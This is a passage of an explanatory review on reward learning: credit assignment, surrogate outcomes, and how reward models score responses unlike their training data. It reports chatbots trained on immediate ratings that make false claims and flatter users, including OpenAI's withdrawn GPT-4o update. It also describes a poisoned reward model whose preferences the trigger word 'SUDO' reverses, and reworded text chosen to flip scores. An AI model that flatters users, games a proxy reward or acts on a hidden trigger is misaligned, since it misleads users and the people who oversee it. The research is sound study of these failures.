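| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| Minerva | 90.6 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
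| MATH-500 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five benchmarks, but the differences are small. On the AIME tests they range from half a question to two questions, and Ielanskyi and colleagues give no range across repeated training runs. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, so GRPO might have closed some of the gap with the same amount.

The reference solution also introduces error when the model finds a valid proof by a different route. The model's steps may do little to make the reference solution more probable, so they receive too little credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that this error can only make their estimate of a state's value too low. They expect it to be rare in mathematics because they consider solutions there largely unique. A segment could also gain credit by resembling the reference solution without helping the model reach the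 answer.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can also learn from final answers, without a person marking each line. The developer stops a solution after each line, has a model complete it several times, and labels the line with the share of completions that reach the correct answer. If six of eight completions succeed after line two and one of eight after line three, the labels are 0.75 and 0.13, and line three probably contains a mistake.

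Each label is a value estimate for the model that wrote the completions, so a wrong line gets a high label if that model usually corrects the error later. A process reward model trained on such labels learns to predict value instead of correctness.

The labels also take a lot of computing to produce. Ielanskyi and colleagues generated 20 completions at each of up to 40 points in solutions to the MATH-500 problems, which took about 80 hours of GPU time. Around five completions per point were enough to bring the standard deviation of the estimates below 0.1. Cutting completions short saves computing but discards many that would have reached the right answer, which makes the labels less accurate.

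### Credit for a step that accompanies success

A step can earn credit without causing the outcome, as short questions did in the earlier example. Suppose tutors praise 50 of 100 students halfway through a lesson, choosing those who seem to understand. Of those 50, 45 later pass, compared with 5 of the other 50, and the praise itself makes no difference. If the transcripts don't show who understood, a good predictor puts the chance of passing at 0.5 before the halfway point, 0.9 after praise and 0.1 if the tutor gives none. RUDDER then gives praise a reward of 0.4 and its absence −0.4.

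If the transcript shows a correct answer just before the praise, the prediction rises at the answer instead, and the praise gets almost no credit. The credit goes to the first visible sign of success, whether or not that sign caused the success.

Completions can separate the two cases better than recorded lessons can. Having a model continue the same solution with and without a particular line, then comparing its success rates, shows how the line affects that model's success. Nobody can restart a student from the middle of a lesson, and if a language model plays the student, the comparison measures the effect on the simulated student, not a real one.

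Selvakumar describes RUDDER's credit as statistical for this reason and proposes testing which parts of a state an action changes. The test compares how often each part changes under one action versus another, then gives credit only to decisions that make a difference. In a simulated watch-repair task, one decision at the start determines a return 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, the new method took an average of 1,532 episodes to learn the decision reliably, while RUDDER took 3,327. Selvakumar implemented both methods, and the task is small enough that every part of the state is visible.

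Selvakumar considers such a test impractical for a language model agent and instead uses a rule of thumb, crediting tool calls that change stored data. Success on a set of app-based tasks rose from 35% to 46%, but each method had only one training run. A tool call can also change data without helping to finish the task.

### When a wrong estimate leaves the best policy unchanged

Wrong credit does not necessarily make a bad policy score best. Suppose a tutor model that praises every student wastes enough time to lower the pass rate from 50% to 45%. RUDDER still gives 0.4 for each word of praise, but it also adds a final reward equal to the true outcome minus the last prediction. That prediction is 0.9 after praise, so the correction averages 0.45 − 0.9, or −0.45. A tutor that never praises receives −0.4 at the halfway point and then an average correction of 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. The total reward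 therefore averages −0.05 with praise and 0 without it, so the tutor that never praises still scores higher.

| Policy | True pass rate | Average total under RUDDER | Final prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises everyone | 0.45 | 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Praises no one | 0.50 | 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.50 | 0.1 |

Both columns use the same predictor, with the same mistake. With the correction included, the tutor that never praises correctly scores higher. If the final prediction is the objective instead, the tutor that praises everyone scores far higher, although fewer of its students pass.

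Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove a general result called return equivalence. If two decision problems differ only in their rewards, and every policy has the same expected total reward in both, then the best policies are the same. This is because the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, and redistributing reward doesn't change any policy's expected total.

Potential-based reward shaping gives a related guarantee, which the field credits to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The developer keeps the original reward and adds a bonus for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

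F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any fixed function of the state, including a poor guess at its value. Over a whole episode of T steps, after discounting, the bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all states between the first and last cancel. If the final potential is zero, the bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy faces the same starting states, so the bonuses cannot change which policy is best. In the praise example, the potential could be 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after praise and 0 at the end. Praise then adds a bonus of 0.4 and the end of the lesson adds −0.9, so each student's total is the true result minus 0.5.

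A bonus of 0.4 for praise would favour praise if nothing were subtracted later. So would a potential that stays high at the end of a lesson in which the tutor gave praise. Redistribution also has a condition, which is that its rewards must add up to the original return. Ielanskyi and colleagues require their segment weights to sum to 1 for this reason, but in the main experiment they divided the weights by the sum of their absolute values. Changes of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 have absolute values that sum to 1, so dividing would leave them unchanged, with a sum of only 0.6. The guarantee may therefore not hold exactly for that experiment.

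Both guarantees also concern the best policy, which training may never reach. A learner that relies only on immediate rewards will favour praise until the predictor has adjusted to new results. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a variant that also estimates later rewards, so that imperfect predictions do less damage. Shaping leaves the original reward delayed, and learning can remain very slow. In Trace-Back, the original form of shaping still needed more than 170,000 episodes. Ielanskyi and colleagues accept that language models never fully converge in practice, so a method that learns faster usually produces a better policy. By the same reasoning, poor credit assignment can leave a developer with a worse policy even when the theorem holds.

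### When the estimate replaces the outcome

RUDDER's correction uses the true outcome of each new episode, and shaping adds its bonuses to the true reward. A developer with a rough reward model and real exam results could therefore use the model's score as a potential and keep the exam result as the reward. Without exam results for the new lessons, the developer has to optimise the score itself, and neither guarantee applies.

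Some methods use learned rewards as the objective but keep collecting outcomes. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, fit step rewards so that their sum matches the recorded return of each episode, then train the policy on the step rewards alone. The sum can be wrong for a new kind of episode, and nothing corrects it within that episode, but the next fit includes the policy's new episodes and their true returns. In some simulated tasks, policies trained this way did better than policies trained on the true reward for each step.

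A return can also be a weighted sum of the rewards at each step. In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) note that people judging an experience give extra weight to its most striking moments, so one insult may outweigh an hour of patient teaching. Their model therefore learns an importance weight for each step as well as a reward. Like Qu and colleagues, they alternate between training the policy and refitting the reward model to new outcomes.

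Refitting would eventually correct the mistake about praise. Once the tutor praised everyone and 55% of the students failed, praise would no longer predict a pass, and its reward would fall. The reward model trained on citations, described earlier, can't be corrected this way because there are no new outcomes to refit it to.

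## When a short-term measure predicts a long-term effect

Until new outcomes are available, a developer has to trust that a proxy which tracked the outcome in past cases will also track it for untried actions. Suppose a tutoring company's records show that students who answer the next practice question correctly usually pass the exam a month later. The company wants to know whether a new kind of hint helps, but it has no exam results with the hint yet, so it counts correct answers instead.

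Unfortunately, the hint all but gives the answer away. The table compares 100 students taught without it and 100 similar students taught with it.

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the next question correctly | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, later passed | 40 (80%) | 40 (50%) |
| Answered it wrongly | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, later passed | 10 (20%) | 2 (10%) |
| Total passes | 50 | 42 |

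In both columns, students who answer correctly are more likely to pass. The hint produces many more correct answers, yet fewer students pass. If the company applied the old pass rates to the new answers, it would expect 80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 68 passes, a gain of 18, but the number of passes actually falls by 8. The old records were accurate, but they described students whose correct answers mostly came from understanding the material.

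Statisticians call a proxy used to predict a long-term effect a surrogate. In the surrogate paradox, an action raises a surrogate that normally accompanies a good outcome, but makes the outcome worse.

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher death rate than other survivors, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The CAST investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats. If it did, they randomly assigned the patient to receive either that drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Arrhythmia, which the doctors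 had hoped to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups. Both drugs would have appeared to work if the investigators had measured only extra beats.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which a surrogate can stand in for the outcome. Once we know the surrogate, knowing whether someone received the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome. With s for the surrogate, z for the outcome and W for the treatment (1 if given, 0 if not), this means

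P(z | s, W = 1) = P(z | s, W = 0)

The hint fails this test. Among students who answered correctly, 80% passed without the hint and only 50% passed with it.

The criterion requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and that no unrecorded cause influence both the surrogate and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such a cause can violate the criterion even when the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. For example, a change to an online service could raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention.

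Suppose 100 attentive and 100 distracted students use a practice app, and heavy use lowers every student's chance of passing an exam by 10 percentage points, perhaps because they sleep less. Attentive students pass 90% of the time with light use and 80% with heavy use. For distracted students, the figures are 30% and 20%. If 80 of the attentive students and 20 of the distracted ones are heavy users, 68% of heavy users pass, compared with 42% of light users. The company then sends daily reminders that turn everyone into a heavy user. From its records, it would predict a pass rate of 68%, but the true rate falls from 55% to 50%. The prediction is wrong even though the reminders affect the exam only through use of the app. Heavy users had passed more often because more of them were attentive.

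### The surrogate index

A single test score rarely captures everything that teaching does for a student, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The method uses data from an experiment, which show who received the treatment and their short-term results but not yet their final outcomes. It also uses older records that contain both the same short-term measures and the final outcomes. These records don't have to include who received the treatment.

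Let s now stand for all the short-term measures and x for a person's background, such as age and past earnings. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the older records among people with the same s and x:

μ(s, x) = E[z | s, x]

In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect of the treatment is the difference between the two groups' average index:

effect = average of μ(s, x) with the treatment − average of μ(s, x) without it

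Suppose a linear index based on the older records predicts a graduation rate 2 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics, and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2, their estimated effect on graduation is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8 percentage points.

A reward model fitted to recorded outcomes by squared error closely resembles this index, because it also estimates average outcomes from past cases, which developers then apply to new ones.

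Athey and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the true average effect under three assumptions. First, among people with the same background, the group someone joins must be unrelated to how that person would fare with or without the treatment. Random assignment ensures this. Second, Prentice's criterion must hold, given s and x. Third, people with the same s and x must have the same distribution of outcomes in the older records and in the experiment, an assumption called comparability. Earlier researchers had relied on comparability but, according to Athey and colleagues, rarely stated it.

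Comparability can fail in advertising. If the older records come from informative advertisements, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no such interest, so an index built on clicks alone would predict too many purchases. Athey and colleagues suggest adding time spent on the seller's website to the index, which should reduce the error. They make the same argument for using several school tests, since a teacher can more easily prepare pupils for one test than for many.

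If Prentice's criterion or comparability fails, the calculation still gives the treatment's effect on the index, which may differ from its effect on the outcome. Researchers cannot detect the failure from the experiment and the older records alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a different method in response to the index's weakness when some causes are unrecorded.

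### Predicting nine years of employment

Athey and colleagues tested their index on GAIN, a Californian job programme for welfare recipients in the 1980s. The Riverside experiment assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Researchers had employment records for the following 36 quarters, so the true effect was known. Over those nine years, the programme raised the quarterly employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

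Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results to see how early they could have predicted this figure. They fitted the index to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using each person's background and early employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares the index's estimate with Riverside's employment gain up to the same date.

| Quarters of early data | Average gain so far (points) | Estimate from the index (points) |
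|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the effect on employment was large at first and then faded. Projecting the first six quarters forward would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%. The index came close to the true effect because it was estimated from data on how far early employment carried over into later years in the other counties. It was also close for earnings, with an estimate after six quarters of $239 a quarter against a true effect of $249.

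After one quarter, the index greatly underestimated the programme's effect. Using the full nine years of data, Athey and colleagues compared Riverside people with similar backgrounds and first-quarter results. Those in the programme had an employment rate 5.2 percentage points higher over the nine years, so the early measures had missed most of its effect. When the comparison used six quarters of results, the difference was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

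Comparability fit the data less well. Even after six quarters, people in Riverside had a long-term employment rate 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere, a gap of three standard errors. The estimate may have stayed accurate because a gap that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when their averages are subtracted. The gap would not have cancelled out if the programme had worked only on people for whom Riverside was unusual.

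Much of the precision comes from the assumptions. If Athey and colleagues drop Prentice's criterion and keep comparability, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points. They also needed the nine-year results to learn that six quarters were enough. They propose that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several experiments, for use in later studies of similar programmes.

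### Recommendations and advertising

Online platforms can check their proxies far more often than economists can. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A typical question was how to use a week of data on clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs. Microsoft researchers had reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction.

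In a larger check published by Netflix, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) predicted results at 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measure. The statistical conclusions from the predictions matched those from the 63-day measurements about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a clear benefit at 63 days. Most of the changes probably had no clear effect at either date, which makes a high rate of agreement easier to reach.

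Reversals do happen, and several of the public examples concern the quality of what people see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality terms from its ranking | Impressions rise by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity is lower after two years |
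| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time falls by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |
| Bing deliberately returns less relevant results | People put more effort into refining their searches | They come back less often |

A recommender trained on the early results would have learned to show more clickbait and send more notifications. The workshop's participants suspected that publications exaggerate how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting reading. But Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually stop clearly harmful experiments early, so companies know less about how well a proxy predicts long-term harm.

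The rarity of reversals among engineers' changes is also weak evidence that a trained policy will avoid them. An engineer proposes a change for a reason and tests it a few times. Training tries many thousands of responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it is more likely to find the rare response that raises the proxy and damages the outcome. One participant described how people can do this too. If engagement after 7 days has predicted engagement after 60 days, a team can send everyone a notification every 7 days. This raises 7-day engagement, which then no longer predicts 60-day engagement as it did before.

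Researchers have also tested predictions from past records against an advertising experiment. Pandora, an internet radio service, varied how many advertisements listeners heard over 21 months. Researchers then used several standard statistical methods to try to estimate the long-term effects from ordinary usage records. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the methods were often biased and sometimes gave the wrong sign. Even a randomised test can end too soon, since some effects after a year were more than double those at two months. For these reasons, the participants preferred to learn a surrogate from past experiments when enough exist, and to run at least a few long experiments to check it.

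A good predictor of a late outcome can make a better training target than an early result. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Sigerson and colleagues trained a rule for targeting customers on a surrogate index that predicted revenue over 18 months. With one month of data, the index gave nearly the same average effect as the actual revenue later did. When they trained the rule directly on revenue from the first one to six months, they could not detect any improvement over the company's existing practice. The rule trained on the index performed similarly to one trained on the true 18-month revenue, but they caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

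### Showing raters what happened next

Immediate ratings are also flawed as surrogates because a chatbot can raise them with false claims, as in the simulated shop described earlier. Liang and colleagues designed RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) to remove the incentive to make such claims.

The rater compares two services after seeing a simulated result for each. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, simulated both the rater and the results. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks, which covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

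The simulation may predict the wrong outcome, but Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do little harm to training as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. If the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulation, the chatbot can't exploit those errors by exaggerating.

As in the shop, training on immediate ratings worsened the true result in the restaurant and course tasks, while training with simulated consequences improved it. The shopping chatbot trained with simulated consequences also carried some of its honesty over to other subjects, though it had trained only on shopping. It averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings. Differences were smaller on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Its sycophancy rate was 0.667, compared with 0.685 before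 training and 0.700 for the version trained on immediate ratings.

These consequences were unusually easy to simulate because a table of product features showed whether a television had 8K resolution. No such table exists for the effect of medical advice on someone's health a year later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations, and any error in them that a chatbot's wording can influence would bring back the original problem.

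### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI encountered the weakness of immediate ratings in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

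The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said this signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but concluded that the update's changes had weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI had already admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not think enough about how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

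*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers noticed the model seemed slightly "off" before its release, but their instructions concerned tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of favourable A/B tests, in which some users tried the new version. These tests were a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well when users evaluate it, whether or not its advice is good.

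OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. To train on long-term satisfaction, it must either wait to measure it or predict it, and a prediction needs the same checks as any other surrogate. Even a correct measurement of satisfaction can miss bad advice, because someone who never discovers that the advice was bad can remain satisfied with it for years.

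### Waiting for the real outcome

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to forecast events without using a surrogate for the outcome. It stores each forecast and calculates the reward after the event. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will be between 84 and 85 degrees Fahrenheit.

Every day the system gathers about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, spread across different subjects. At eight in the evening, the model searches the web and gives a probability for each event, making four separate attempts per question. Half an hour after the same time the next day, the system looks up the answers. If the forecast was p and the outcome z is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, the reward is

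−(p − z)²

A forecast of 0.8 earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. This formula favours honest probabilities. If an event's true chance is q, the expected reward is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

The expected reward has slope 2(q − p) with respect to p, so it is highest when p equals q. After the rewards arrive, the system retrieves the stored searches and forecasts and updates the model with GRPO, which compares several attempts at one question.

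Han and colleagues trained three open models with three to eight billion parameters for eight days. They tested the original models and each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while the squared error and the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell. The models improved in most subjects. All three also did better on a separate set of questions that included multiple choice and numerical forecasts, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

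The experiment compared trained and untrained models, so it doesn't establish that real outcomes train a better forecaster than a good proxy would. The models could also look up the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Han and colleagues leave open how much this helped, and part of the gain may come from learning to find other people's forecasts.

Even with a delay of only one day, an average of 36% of the questions had no answer at the scheduled time over five days of observation, because websites published late or organisers postponed or cancelled events. The system discards these questions after one failed attempt, which wastes the forecasts and leaves a training set with too few delayed events. Han and colleagues name longer delays as a problem for future work.

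Waiting for the outcome also suits forecasting because a prediction of tomorrow's temperature doesn't change the temperature. A tutor's line is supposed to change what the student learns, so we can observe the outcome only for the line the tutor used. If the exam is six months away, the result arrives long after the tutor model has changed, and it applies to lines that the current version may no longer write.

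## How reward models score responses unlike their training data

A reward model often has to score responses unlike any in its training data. A difference between a model's training inputs and its later inputs is called a distribution shift.

A reward model can score responses accurately after one kind of change from its training data and fail badly after another. Suppose a company fits a reward model to human tutors' lessons on fractions and uses it to train an AI tutor. The AI tutor may later teach a new topic, such as grammar. It may keep the meaning but change the wording, writing "have another go" where the human tutors wrote "try again". Training against the reward model's score may also lead it to write lines that no human tutor would, such as ten short questions in a row.

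Researchers usually measure how well a reward model scores unfamiliar responses by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response labelled as better. Guessing gets 50%. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that accuracy usually reaches at most 60% to 75% even on held-out comparisons similar to the training data, partly because people disagree or make mistakes when they label pairs.

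### Scores from a separate layer and scores from word probabilities

Developers can obtain a score from a language model in two ways. The usual reward model, as described earlier, ends in a weighted sum. With h for the numbers that the final layer receives, called the hidden representation, and u for that layer's weights, the score is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

The alternative has no extra layer. It compares the probability that the language model gives to a response with the probability it gave before training:

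r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of writing y in answer to x, π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, and β is a fixed positive number. If training doubles a response's probability, its score rises from 0 to 0.69β. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, produces this kind of score as a by-product.

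In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call the usual kind of reward model explicit and the alternative implicit. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. But earlier researchers had found that implicit models tend to rank unfamiliar responses less accurately, and Razin and colleagues looked for the reason.

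They first analysed a simplified case in which training leaves the hidden representations alone. After one comparison between a chosen response and a rejected one, an explicit model's score for a new response changes by

η(1 − P) h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where P is the probability the model had given to the rater's choice. This is the update for the linear score again, with hidden representations in place of counted features. A new response gains if its representation lies closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Credit for "try again" can therefore spread to "have another go", just as a penalty for "poison" can spread to "toxin".

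Implicit models depend much more on the exact words. Suppose every response is a single word and the training data rank "Yes" above "No". The language model has a separate row of weights for each word in its vocabulary. The loss depends only on the difference between the two words' scores, so training changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". "Agreed" and "Disagree" still have equal scores afterwards, so the model cannot rank them. Razin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an implicit model's accuracy on unseen words stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit model can rank the unseen words correctly if their representations are arranged suitably.

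An implicit reward model can score longer responses less accurately than chance. When the text so far suggests agreement, training raises the probability of the exact words in the chosen responses and lowers the probability of other words that would fit. When the text suggests disagreement, training lowers the probability of the exact words in the rejected responses, which raises the probability of other ways to disagree. Training can therefore lower the scores of paraphrased good responses and raise the scores of paraphrased bad ones.

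Razin and colleagues produced this reversal with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and labelled them as chosen, then wrote four that disagreed and labelled them as rejected. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time.

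Ordinary preference data gave less extreme results. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for six language models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same data set | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
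| Mathematics | New examples from the same data set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set, worded differently | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models were more accurate after rewording, as the analysis predicts, but not on new topics. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points more accurate on mathematics and code, a result Razin and colleagues leave for future work to explain. After training on mathematics, both kinds had close to chance accuracy on chat and code. A separate final layer therefore makes a reward model more robust to some changes of wording, but not reliably to changes of topic.

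Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do badly because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The test puzzle was to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. The implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, even though they never wrote a correct route.

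### When a rule fits only one topic

A reward model can fail on a new topic because it learned a rule that happened to work on its training topic. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, built a small example from lists of food. Each list had four items from one category, such as fruits, and one from another. The reward model had to give its highest score to the odd one out. They trained it on lists built around one category, then tested it on lists built around each of four others.

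Average accuracy on new categories was 31.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. Wu and Choudhury's explanation is that a model trained on fruit learned to choose whatever was not a fruit. This rule always works on the training lists, but it doesn't help find a sauce among four desserts.

Wu and Choudhury inferred the rule from the low accuracy and did not test for it directly. The rule also can't fully explain that accuracy. A model that followed only this rule would have to guess when given four desserts and a sauce, and would never choose the apple when given four desserts and an apple. If the odd items came equally from the other categories, its accuracy would be 15%, about half the average they observed.

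Accuracy also varied widely. A model trained on fruits was right 9% of the time on snacks but 65% on vegetables, and one trained on vegetables was right 71% of the time on fruits. Perhaps these models had learned something like "not a plant", which would be right about 80% of the time on lists of fruit. Such a rule would work on similar categories and fail on distant ones, much as the pigeons responded less to colours further from the training colour.

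More lists of fruit would not correct the mistake, because "not a fruit" is right on all of them. Labelled lists of vegetables would correct it, but a developer may have no labels for a new topic. Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, uses unlabelled examples of the new topic. It adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model to estimate how far apart the representations of old and new examples are. Training then adjusts the language model to make the two sets of representations harder to tell apart while keeping the chosen and rejected responses from the old topic separate. Average accuracy on the food lists rose to 55.9%.

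A theorem motivates the method. If a reward model's score changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs, then

error on the new topic ≤ error on the old topic + (K/2) × distance between the topics

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one collection of examples into the other. DIAL tries to reduce both terms on the right. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL can still align the wrong things. Suppose the labelled lists contain four fruits and a vegetable, and the unlabelled ones contain four vegetables and a fruit. The model could match fruits with vegetables and keep the rule "not a fruit". More varied unlabelled lists would make this mismatch harder.

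Preferences carried over better in some realistic settings. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a model trained only on the old labels, DIAL, and a model trained on labels from the new setting.

| Change from training to test | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers to Korean, Thai or Chinese translations | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| Formal rewrites of Reddit answers to the original posts | 67 | 70 | 73 |
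| Ten labelled safety examples to the full safety data set | 84 | 92 | 100 |

Training on English labels alone lost only about four points in the other languages, and DIAL recovered them. DIAL did less well on school essays. Wu and Choudhury trained the reward model on ratings of short fragments, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, then used it to score whole essays. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human marks, or 0.58 with DIAL, compared with 0.86 after training on marked essays. The fragment ratings lacked much of the information needed to judge a whole essay. This test is the closest to scoring a tutor's individual lines to predict an exam result.

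### Keeping what the language model already knew

Training on preferences can also damage knowledge that would have helped with new topics. The final layer of a reward model starts with random weights, so its early corrections may distort representations that the network learned from a vast amount of text. Yang, Ding and colleagues, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, a 2024 conference paper, kept the language model's original output layer and trained it alongside the new one. Their loss is

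(1 − a) × preference loss + a × text loss

where a is a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the text loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the chosen response. The same hidden representations must then serve for writing text as well as scoring it. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a model with two billion parameters.

| Test | Usual loss, 400,000 pairs | With text loss, 400,000 pairs | Usual loss, 40,000 pairs | With text loss, 40,000 pairs |
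|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training data set | 72.1 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| HHH-Alignment (helpful, honest and harmless replies) | 73.4 | 79.8 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers) | 71.2 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 73.0 |

The text loss helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and on HHH-Alignment it improved accuracy more than having ten times as many labels. A model that kept its representations fixed and trained only its final layers had the lowest accuracy in nearly every comparison. The usual reward model was slightly more accurate on HHH-Alignment than on data like its training data, so unfamiliar pairs are not always harder, because some data sets have clearer differences between their responses.

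The benefit may depend on the task. In Wu and Choudhury's experiments, the same kind of text loss raised the essay correlation from 0.52 to 0.57 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 75% in the test with ten labelled examples. On the translated Reddit answers, it made little difference on average. A model that sees the same ten responses many times may learn to reproduce them without learning much about what made them good.

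### Rewording chosen to change a score

A reward model with high average accuracy on paraphrases can still have weaknesses that a deliberate search would find. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from ETH Zürich, measured how often small edits could reverse a correct preference.

For paraphrases, the researchers calculated which words most influenced the score and had GPT-4o rewrite the text at those places while preserving its meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the reward model preferred the other response. In a separate test, they added a warning to the better response, such as a statement that it might be harmful or misleading, and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five pairs of phrases. Another test used a reward model that other researchers had trained to reverse its preferences when a prompt contained the word "SUDO".

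The table gives results for comparisons of harmless and harmful chatbot replies. The reversal rates cover only pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly before the edit.

| Reward model | Correct before the edit (%) | Reversed by paraphrase (%) | Reversed by added phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 |
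| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 |

The word "SUDO" reversed 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct preferences. For the first Skywork model, paraphrasing reversed 586 of about 1,430 correct preferences. Only about 37% of all the pairs were ranked correctly at the start and throughout the search.

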